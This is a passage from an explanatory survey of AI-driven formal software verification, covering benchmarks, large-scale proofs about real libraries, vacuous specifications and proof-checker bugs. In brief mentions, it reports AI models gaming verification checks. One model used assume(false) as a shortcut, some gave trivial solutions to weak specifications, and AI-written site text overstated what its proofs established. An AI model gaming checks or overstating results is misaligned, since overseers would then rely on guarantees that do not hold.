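EasyProver, a prover by Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), settles every task in Verina and AlgoVeri, but it scored much lower on a different test with similar programs. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, they had an AI system write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translate them into Lean and generate properties to prove about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 of these properties, with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of the properties about edge cases, such as an empty list, and 31.0% of the explicit contracts.

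These properties involve details that many benchmarks leave out, such as fixed-size integers and arrays that change during a loop. These details alone don't explain the low score, because the VeriContest programs have them too and Serbanuta and colleagues used the same translation tool. Experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, and each came with a program known to satisfy it. An AI agent wrote the new properties, and some of the 943 that EasyProver left unresolved may be false. The VeriContest agents also had three hours per theorem.

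### When the model must also write the specification

Most of the high scores above depend on someone supplying a correct specification. Success rates fall sharply when the model starts from a description in ordinary language.

VeriContest measures each part of the job separately. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.5% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.2%, and a proof for 13.8% when it had the program and specification. It managed all three in a row for only 6.8%. Failures at each step add up, and if the three steps were independent, the expected rate would be

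```
0.975 × 0.572 × 0.138 ≈ 0.077
```

or 7.7%, close to the measured figure. Proofs were the main obstacle then. If a model could prove everything, the same calculation would give about 56%, and nearly all the remaining failures would come from the specification.

Specifications are hard to improve by trial and error because a proof checker can't check whether they are right. VeriContest scores each specification by running it on hidden tests, where it must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A model working on a new problem has no such tests to learn from.

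A more recent end-to-end result is only slightly higher. In *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a team of seven agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. GPT-5.5 had scored 5.5% on the same problems, but the two systems had different repair budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 is also older than the model that proved all the VeriContest theorems, so 7.8% probably understates what the best current models could do.

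The same contrast appears on CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean tasks. Sosso and colleagues' best agent completed 59 of them from start to finish, which requires the model to prove that the specification it wrote is equivalent to a hidden reference version. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on CLEVER, but its prover was given both the specification and a finished program that the researchers had checked by hand.

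On Verina, models used to do far worse at proofs than at programs or specifications. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but only 4.9% of its proofs worked on the first try. Eureka's score of 188 out of 189 covers only proofs, so it doesn't show how often a current model would get the specifications right.

Stanford's *VeriBench* gives some idea of how well agents choose what to prove. Each agent gets a Python program and must write a Lean file with the code, tests and theorems about it. The two strongest agents, based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced files that always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human-written reference files stated. In one task, a function copies data into a fixed amount of space, and the important theorem is that the copy succeeds only if the data fit. A file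 that only describes what the function returns can miss this, even if everything in it is true. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model estimated the coverage, and in a separate test, a model judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.61 with human ratings.

### From single functions to repositories

In larger software, a proof about one function often depends on facts about many others. Some benchmarks consist of individual statements from real projects, each to be proved. NTP4VC has 600 such statements from programs in C and in Why3, another verification language. Eureka proved 585 of them and refuted nine more.

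Statements with many dependencies are harder. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) contains 500 statements from existing Lean projects, along with the files they rely on. Provers had only modest success in its early 2026 tests and did worst when a statement depended on definitions that depended on further definitions.

AI tools can still handle large projects when people have already divided them into lemmas. *Aria*, the system in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), attempted 4,257 lemmas from the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. Across Iris and two other Rocq projects, it proved 73–79% of lemmas on the first attempt and averaged well under one retry per lemma. The original proofs may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from a Lean version of Iris that had no Lean proofs yet. It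 proved them all in under two hours. Aria was given the lemmas, though, and deciding which ones a project needs is often the difficult part.

Vero tests more of the whole job because the agent works on an entire repository. Its 43 Lean repositories are based on real projects in Python, Dafny, Verus and Rocq, and contain 2,705 specifications in total. A person supplies the data types, the list of functions and the specifications. The agent writes all the functions and proves that they meet the specifications. In a small banking example, one specification is that creating an account that does not exist yet gives it a balance of zero. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since any unproved one could hide a bug.

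The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, solved 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes each. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but nine of the 16 repositories it didn't finish still had more than ten specifications left, often because all the remaining specifications in a repository needed the same missing invariant. Ten repositories were not solved by any agent, either when the agents wrote the code or when they received a finished version.

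Ye and colleagues found that successful agents built up a library of lemmas shared across specifications. In 80 of the 82 solved runs, at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications. They also counted the layers of lemmas each specification needed in a successful solution by the best agent. When the other runs had to write the code too, they proved specifications that needed no lemmas 83.9% of the time and those that needed four or more layers 50.6% of the time.

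Agents did better in some repositories and worse in others when they wrote the code themselves. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original. Elsewhere, a change to the code broke proofs in other files. Agents rarely went back to simplify a program when they got stuck on its proof.

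Yao and colleagues tried to improve how the work is organized rather than the model. Their system, CoCo-Prover, tracks which lemmas depend on which, and decides what to prove next and how much effort to put into it. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash and given finished code, it solved 26 of Vero's 43 repositories, while an ordinary coding agent with the same model solved three. GPT-5.5 had already solved 25 with an ordinary agent and finished code, so better organization may mostly help weaker models. Neither test used the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

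### Newest results by class of program

| Class of program | Benchmark | Newest result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Dafny programs with missing proof annotations | DafnyBench | 95.4%, from Ma and colleagues | 2026 |
| Short functions, specification given | Vericoding benchmark | Best single model 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus, 17.9% in Lean, from Bursuc and colleagues | September 2025 |
| Classical algorithms in Lean, specification given | AlgoVeri | 77 of 77, from Ganguly and colleagues | November 2026 |
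| Classical algorithms in Dafny and Verus, specification given | AlgoVeri | 42.9% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, from Zhao and colleagues | February 2026 |
| Short Lean functions, program and specification given | Verina | 188 of 189, from Ganguly and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Short Lean functions, program and specification given | CLEVER | 161 of 161, from Yao and colleagues | October 2026 |
| Competition problems in Rust, program and specification given | VeriContest | 1,007 of 1,007 with Lean proofs, from Serbanuta and colleagues | October 2026 |
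| Short Lean functions, only a description given | CLEVER | 59 of 161, from Sosso and colleagues | 2026 |
| Competition problems in Rust, only a description given | VeriContest, LeetCode part | 7.8% of attempts, from Vempaty and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Single statements from C and Why3 programs | NTP4VC | 585 of 600, from Ganguly and colleagues | November 2026 |
| Whole repositories, specifications given | Vero | 27 of 43, from Ye and colleagues | August 2026 |
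| Whole repositories, code and specifications given | Vero | 26 of 43, from Yao and colleagues | October 2026 |

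## Proofs about real software

AI tools have also begun to prove things about software that people use. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind *lf-lean*, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that AI can remove the years of expert effort such proofs used to take.

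In most of this work, the programs already existed and Claude supplied the proofs, so it isn't vericoding in the narrow sense. It is a useful test of a different kind, because the programmers didn't write the libraries with proofs in mind and Claude could not replace a difficult algorithm with one that was easier to verify.

The main result is Claude's proof that the programs do not crash, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports for 239 entry points. Each entry point is a small test program that passes data into one of the libraries.

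### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The test programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs a program on each and records any crash. A library isn't a complete program, so somebody has to write a short fuzz test that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to the library.

Here is a made-up example in C. The library function `read_message` expects the first byte of the data to give the length of the message that follows:

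```
void read_message(const uint8_t *data, size_t size, uint8_t *out) {
  if (size == 0) return;
  size_t n = data[0];
  for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = data[i + 1];
}

int fuzz_test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  uint8_t out[255];
  read_message(data, size, out);
  return 0;
}
```

Given the input [2, 72, 105], the function copies the two bytes 72 and 105. Given [200, 72, 105], it tries to copy 200 bytes when only two are there, so it also reads the next 198 bytes in memory. The Heartbleed bug was a mistake of this kind.

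A fuzzer would find this bug almost at once, because most random first bytes are too large. A bug that appears only when four particular bytes have particular values is harder to find, because only about one random input in 4.3 billion triggers it. Good fuzzers improve on those odds by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they still can't try every input.

A fuzz test already fixes which code to run and what counts as a failure. To turn it into a theorem, Anthropic and Theorem replaced "for the inputs we tried" with "for every input":

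```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,
    fuzz_test(x) exits normally
```

"Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers put in their own code). Memory-safety errors are distinct from crashes because a program that reads the wrong memory often keeps running. No computer could prove the theorem by testing every input, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

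In the example, a proof has to show that every read stays inside the data. The program reads `data[i + 1]` only when i < n, so i + 1 is at most n, and the read is safe if n < size. But n comes from the first byte of the input, and nothing in the program limits it. The proof fails because it needs n < size, which is not always true. This missing condition can be used to find an input that breaks the program.

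Adding `if (n >= size) return;` before the loop fixes this. Then i + 1 ≤ n < size on every pass, so the proof succeeds for data of any length.

Failed proofs led Claude to hundreds of real bugs, all of which fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote fixes. If a library needed one, the theorem applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still running the old version has the bug and isn't covered by the proof.

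### Why the proofs are about machine code

A compiler translates C into machine code, the instructions that a computer runs, and Claude's proofs are about the machine code. The instruction set is RISC-V, an open design with comparatively few and simple instructions.

To reason about machine code, a proof needs a mathematical model of the processor. The model's state consists of the contents of the registers (the processor's small internal storage slots), the contents of memory and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction has a rule that gives the next state. For example, the RISC-V instruction

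```
lbu a0, 1(a1)
```

copies one byte into register a0 from the address in a1 plus 1. A compiler could use it for the read in `read_message`. The proof must show that whenever the program reaches this instruction, that address lies inside the data. Loops still need invariants, just as in Dafny, but the invariants now describe registers and addresses instead of named variables.

A proof about compiled code takes much more work than a proof about C, but a compiler bug can't undermine it, because it covers whatever the compiler produced. The approach also works for any programming language, and nobody has to rewrite an old library in Dafny or Verus first.

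### The limits of the guarantee

The theorems depend on a number of conditions, most of which EconoTimes lists:

- They cover only the 239 entry points. Library functions that no fuzz test reaches could still crash.
- The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The program is sequential, with a single thread.
- The program is a static binary, which means that all the library code it uses is in one file. Most installed software loads shared libraries when it starts.
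- The program has a fixed memory budget.
- Linux itself is a model. When the program asks the operating system for memory, for example, the proof relies on a formal description of how Linux responds.

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and with shared libraries. The proofs therefore cover different machine code from what most people run, though it is compiled from the same source code.

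The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Claude failed to prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets, along with proofs for targets that needed no code changes. Outsiders can check the published proofs with Rocq.

### How much proof, and how much work

The finished proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, a figure that both OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, give. OpenNET adds that a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. At that size, 239 proofs would come to

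```
239 × 600,000 ≈ 143 million
```

lines, which is close enough to 180 million if some binaries were larger. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions "a billion lines of Rocq" for the same project. That number fits the others only if it includes something more, such as abandoned attempts, or if Keles meant it loosely. For the size of the finished proofs, 180 million is the better figure.

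Together, Claude's proofs are about 900 times as long as the seL4 kernel's proof. Anthropic says the work took a few weeks, compared with seL4's 20 person-years. If all 15 people who signed the announcement had worked full time for four weeks, that would be a little over one person-year, although the tools they built on may have taken much longer.

The saving came from having a model write text that people would otherwise have had to write, not from finding shorter proofs. Claude wrote about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, while the seL4 team wrote about 23 per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions. The seL4 proof also established much more, because it showed that the kernel does what its specification requires. The comparison shows how cheap it has become to write proofs in bulk, but not how much a second seL4 would cost.

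### Not crashing and doing the right thing

A program can satisfy a no-crash theorem without meeting its specification. A program that does nothing never crashes. Neither does a version of the array program from the first section that always returns the first element, but it fails its specification on [4, 9, 2].

The benchmarks require a proof that each function does its particular job, so every function needs its own specification. Absence of crashes is a single property that applies to nearly all software, so the project could cover 123 libraries without anyone defining what each library was for. Keles complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and it is easy to confuse these two meanings, that a program does its job and that it doesn't crash.

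The bugs that a no-crash theorem misses are also hard to find by other methods. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as a conflict between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

The same gap would matter for a learned policy. Suppose someone proved that a car's code for multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results never crashes. The proof would hold whether the weights were good or terrible, so it would not show whether the car brakes in time.

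Fuzz tests can narrow the gap if they contain assertions. A test could compress some data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. Proving that this assertion never fails establishes something about what the library does. How much each of the 239 theorems establishes therefore depends on what the fuzz test checks.

Two smaller results from the same project prove more than the absence of crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard, RFC 1950. Many of the standard's rules are unrelated to crashing. For example, the first two bytes of the compressed data, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. The common pair 120 and 156 passes, because 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876 = 31 × 996. A decompressor that skipped this check would still run, but it would accept some damaged files.

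The other result is closer to vericoding, since the program was new. It is an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of Python, with a Verus proof that it behaves like CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers also ran both interpreters on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 differences were all due to known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

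Testing is still useful after a proof like this. The proof compares the new interpreter with a formal description of CPython's behaviour, and running the real CPython can help check whether that description is accurate.

### The same approach on ordinary processors

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are working on the x86 processors that Anthropic and Theorem left out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a run of one x86 program on Linux, from when the operating system starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

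Even a tiny program is complicated at this level, partly because of glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use. Before the programmer's code runs, glibc sets up memory and picks the fastest version of various routines for the processor. The version it picked of `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The RISC-V version in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps. Leip estimates that a plain C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its main function starts as one on RISC-V with musl.

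The theorem is that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. The program could still crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but the theorem restricts what it can do in that case, such as what it can print.

The assumptions are narrow. The processor must match the one in Zellic's test machine, Linux must grant every request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. As in the RISC-V work, the program is static and single-threaded.

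AI models working under expert guidance produced this result in about six weeks, from mid-September 2026 to its publication on October 30. Much of that work went into the model of the processor and into lemmas that later proofs can reuse. The result is evidence that the method works on x86, but there won't be evidence that it works on hundreds of libraries until those later proofs appear.

### Compression that loses nothing

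Another project, lean-zip, started from scratch instead of proving facts about an old library. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote a new implementation of zlib in Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data. If C is the compressor and D the decompressor, the theorem has the form

```
D(C(x)) = x
```

This property describes the program's job much better than "it does not crash" does. A compressor that dropped one byte in a million would violate the property even if it never crashed.

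The equation is still not a full description. If C and D both return their input unchanged, the equation holds but nothing gets smaller. C and D could also satisfy it with a private format that no other software can read. Ruling out a private format requires a proof of conformance to the published standard, like the one for the Linux kernel's zlib.

The equation also applies only to data that the program's own compressor produced. A damaged or malicious file from the internet may not equal C(x) for any x, and then the theorem doesn't constrain what D does with it. Fuzz tests use files like these to look for crashes, so a no-crash theorem and a round-trip theorem cover different risks.

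The proof is about the program as written in Lean. Anyone who runs the program also relies on Lean's compiler and on the supporting code that Lean programs need. The binary-level projects avoid this reliance.

### A whole application

Signal Shot, a more ambitious project, aims to verify the messaging app Signal. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which helped create the original vericoding benchmark, presents it on its website. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites it as an example of current efforts to verify major applications from end to end. It was still in progress in August 2026, so it isn't yet evidence that AI tools can do this.

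Even writing the specification would be a challenge. An app that sent every message unencrypted could satisfy both kinds of theorem above, because it might never crash and the recipient would get exactly what the sender wrote. But Signal's users care that nobody else can read the message, and to state that formally, somebody has to define what an attacker can see and do.

### Which benchmark limits remain

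Program length is less of a barrier than the benchmarks might suggest. Claude handled an unsimplified binary with 18,000 instructions, which is far larger than a typical benchmark solution of under 100 lines. Zellic's proof also covers a program that reads input and writes output while it runs, whereas a benchmark function usually receives all its input at the start.

The Anthropic and Zellic projects both assume a single thread, but machine-code proofs can cover concurrency. A Rocq proof from September 2026 about xv6, an operating system for teaching, covers every possible interleaving of steps on eight RISC-V cores that share memory, along with interrupts and power cycles. But xv6 is far smaller than the operating systems people use every day.

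These projects also do not show that models have become good at writing specifications. The specifications for the no-crash theorems came from existing fuzz tests, and a published standard was available for the zlib proof.

These proofs also leave out the physical world. In a fuzz test, the program receives a string of bytes that doesn't depend on what it does. But when a car brakes, the gap to the vehicle in front changes, which changes the next sensor reading. A proof that the car stays clear of that vehicle therefore needs a model of how the car moves, as well as its software.

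## What a passed check establishes

When a checker accepts a vericoded program, the resulting guarantee is conditional. Write P for the program, Pre and Post for its precondition and postcondition, and M for the mathematical model of the machine that the proof uses. The guarantee is

```
If the trusted base is right, then in M,
for every input x:  Pre(x) implies Post(x, P(x))
```

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people think it means. It includes the checker, the machine model, the specification and any other assumptions, but not the AI model that wrote the proof. If any part of the trusted base is wrong, a program can pass the check and still be wrong.

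### Specifications that are too weak

The contract for the array program in the first section allows only one answer. Suppose somebody replaces its two postconditions with the requirement that the result is not negative:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. It returns 0 on [5, 3, 7], and the proof is valid because 0 ≥ 0. Under the same contract, Dafny would reject a program that finds the largest element, because the largest element of [−3, −1] is −1.

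A specification is vacuous if it is so weak that a wrong or trivial program satisfies it. This can also happen when its precondition can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI tools that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The tool was given a deliberately wrong step, "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). It translated the step into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step has a valid proof.

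A specification that demands too much is easier to notice than one that is too weak, because only the first makes every attempted proof fail. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, includes a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement can't be proved.

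### How often specifications are at fault

Vempaty and colleagues separate three properties that a single "verified" score can hide:

- The verifier accepts the proof.
- The program's postconditions refer to a specification that is stated separately from the program.
- The specification captures what the user wanted.

Researchers rebuilt an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Another 3.4% had some other postcondition, and 94.7% had none. Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves that a program ends and never reads outside an array, but not that its answer is right.

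The 1.9% is easy to misread, because a missing reference to a separate file does not prove that a specification is vacuous. The postcondition can state the whole requirement itself. The earlier system was also not built to prove postconditions. Its prompts contain test cases, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, but Dafny had not proved that their answers were right.

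Vempaty and colleagues' seven-agent system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Some of its verified programs still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on a set of basic Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. The researchers did not determine how often each was the cause.

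The other 1,316 LeetCode programs passed their tests, but only 535 of them also passed VeriContest's checks on the specification. So about a third of the 1,545 verified programs had both working code and a good specification. More than three times as many programs had working code with a faulty specification as failed their tests.

Specifications in published benchmarks have faults too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen solutions for each language and source in their vericoding benchmark. About 9% of the solved tasks had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. These percentages are rough because the sample had at most 125 solutions. Many of the weak Verus specifications came from faulty translation, while some of the weak Lean ones were already weak in the original source. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models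 gave trivial solutions, which the researchers considered correct behaviour. These tasks are still valid tests of proof writing, but not of solving the problem the benchmark's designers intended.

### Testing a specification

A proof checker can't detect a weak specification, but ordinary testing often can. The method is to run the postcondition on outputs that are known to be right or wrong. These are the results for the array [5, 3, 7]:

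| Output | "m is not negative" | "No element is larger than m" | Both original postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 8 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 5 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 0 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

VeriContest scores specifications this way, with a test called Post2Exe that first translates the postcondition into code.

Mutation is one way to get incorrect outputs. A tool makes small changes to a correct program and records what the changed versions return. For example, if it changes `>` to `<` in the array program, the result for [5, 3, 7] is 3, which a good contract must reject. Some changes don't affect the result. If the tool changes `>` to `≥`, the program still returns 7, which the contract should accept.

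These tests can miss a requirement that none of the examples involve, and they need somebody to know the right answers. But a few examples are enough to expose a contract as weak as "m is not negative".

Vempaty and colleagues check each component for references to a separate specification. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and needs no test cases. It catches a program with no postcondition, but a specification that is always true can pass. AI reviewers can look for subtler faults, though they are unreliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

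### Reading the statement

People can also read the specification themselves. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this is much easier than reading the proof. Lean checks the proof, so a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and the statement can be far shorter than the proof.

Some statements look short but depend on long definitions. Buzzard's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The file with one AI-written Lean statement of it imports more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those for the 26 "sporadic" groups.

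He suggests asking four questions about any Lean project, especially one that an AI wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The answer to the first question is sometimes no even when nobody is trying to mislead. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper with Lean code could easily assume so.

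Preconditions need careful reading too. The round-trip theorem for zlib in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* applies only to data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. The AI agent that wrote the proof chose this limit because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

Very large projects can be hard to compile. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he borrowed access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

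For the third question, Lean has a command that lists every axiom (a statement assumed without proof) that a theorem depends on. The editor shows check marks next to a finished theorem even if it relies on an unfinished lemma in another file. The axiom list shows that the theorem depends on an unfinished proof, because Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI agents. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But 13 statements on the site had overstated what the files proved. More kernels could not have caught these errors, because kernels check the Lean proofs and not the website's text.

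### Bugs in the checker

Buzzard's fourth question became urgent in July 2026, when Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd, you always reach 1. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False, a proposition that implies every other.

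De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the fault was a missing check on certain definitions of new data types. Such a definition can have a parameter that the data never use. The kernel builds a simpler helper type before it checks the definition, and that step dropped the unused parameter, so the kernel would not check an invalid expression placed there. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean also checks these parameters. An attacker needed a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

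The developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, had also accepted Kumar's file. Nanoda did check the parameter, but an unrelated bug happened to let the invalid expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug just before the Lean bug became public. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

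Lean's comparator tool did not protect against the bug either, according to Lean release notes. The tool, as described in Lean documentation, runs an untrusted proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves the requested statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The last check is reliable only if the kernel is correct.

Some experts doubt that additional checkers help much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura described cases that partly answer this objection. An AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But these mistakes were found in a deliberate search for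 bugs, so they don't show that a second checker has ever stopped a false proof that somebody relied on.

Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so trusting the proof still requires some trust in that kernel.

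A verified kernel also runs on top of a compiler and a runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and either may have bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its check marks beside a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The bug was in a runtime function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel's logic. The function failed when extracting one byte at an enormous position. To reduce this risk, Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to also exist in Rust's.

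Models do look for shortcuts, as the one in AlphaVerus did with `assume(false)`. But Breitner, who created the con-leche tool used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). On present evidence, weak specifications are a much more common problem than kernel bugs, because they arise in ordinary work without anyone attacking the checker.

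### What the proof assumes about the machine

A correct proof can also fail to apply to the program that people run. Suppose a search program proved correct in Dafny computes the midpoint of two array positions as (lo + hi) / 2. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so the midpoint always lies between the two positions. Somebody then rewrites the program by hand in a language with 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1,500,000,000 and hi is 2,000,000,000, the sum exceeds that limit. On many systems it wraps around to −794,967,296, and the midpoint becomes −397,483,648. The Dafny proof is still correct, but the new program will try to read outside the array.

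Most vericoding proofs are about source code, so anyone relying on them must also trust a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Proofs about machine code, like those for the 123 libraries, remove the need to trust the compiler. Keles still considers the trusted base huge, because the models of the processor and Linux also need to be validated.

Some properties are missing from a model altogether. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because otherwise an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. A proof can't cover this if its model doesn't include time.

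The risk is greater when an AI model reads existing software and writes the formal version itself. The model can leave out an error path, and a proof about the formal version won't reveal the omission. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal version of Etcd's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned more or less the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal versions written by leading AI models scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real software.

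Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a conventional translator with fixed rules where possible, ideally with a proof that the translator is correct. Differential fuzzing takes less work. It runs the formal version and the original program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. This can catch some translation errors, but it can't prove that the two always agree.

### Is specification now the bottleneck?

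Tolmach and Klaus argue that now that proofs take less work, the main difficulty lies in specifications and models. In their example of a queue shared by several processes, somebody has to make several choices before a prover can start. They must decide whether to prove that the queue is memory-safe or that items leave in the order they arrived, and whether to assume the computer can run out of memory. *The Specification Spectrum* raises the same difficulty for large systems, where proving full correctness first requires a complete, error-free specification.

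Keles thinks databases can have clear specifications, but that something like a user interface has no single definition of correctness. He also thinks people used to trust verified systems because researchers staked their reputations on meeting a high standard and the work went through extensive peer review. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and the old kind of review can't keep up. He wants people to drop that phrase and name the properties they proved and what the proof assumes.

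De Moura was more optimistic in February 2026. He argued that a specification is easier to write than a fast program, and that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification. For the array task, that program could sort the numbers and return the last one. An AI model would then write a faster version and prove that the two always give the same result. He expected the bottleneck to be the verification platform's feedback, automation and library of existing proofs. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* names another obstacle. Researchers have built dozens of incompatible models of C, computer memory and concurrency, so proofs from different frameworks are hard to combine.

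The benchmark results support Tolmach and Klaus on tasks that start from a plain-language description. The best systems prove nearly everything in several benchmarks when they receive a good specification, but they succeed far less often when they have to write the specification themselves. Better platforms would help with the remaining difficult proofs, especially in large repositories, but they can't determine what a user wants.

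De Moura's shortcut works well when a trusted program already exists and somebody wants a faster version or a translation into another language. But the new program will reproduce any mistakes in the old one. And for some tasks, such as deciding whether a camera image shows a pedestrian, nobody knows how to write even a slow program that is obviously correct.

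## How a learned policy differs from a program written to be proved

For short ordinary programs with a good specification, AI tools can now prove almost everything. The argument that this success will not carry over to learned policies has five premises:

1. A vericoding tool can choose a program that is easy to prove, but a trained network comes as it is.
2. Proofs follow the structure of a program, and a network's weights show no structure.
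3. Some things a policy must recognize, such as a pedestrian, have no formal definition.
4. The property people want is often false of the trained network on some inputs, and nobody can fix weights the way a programmer fixes a line of code.
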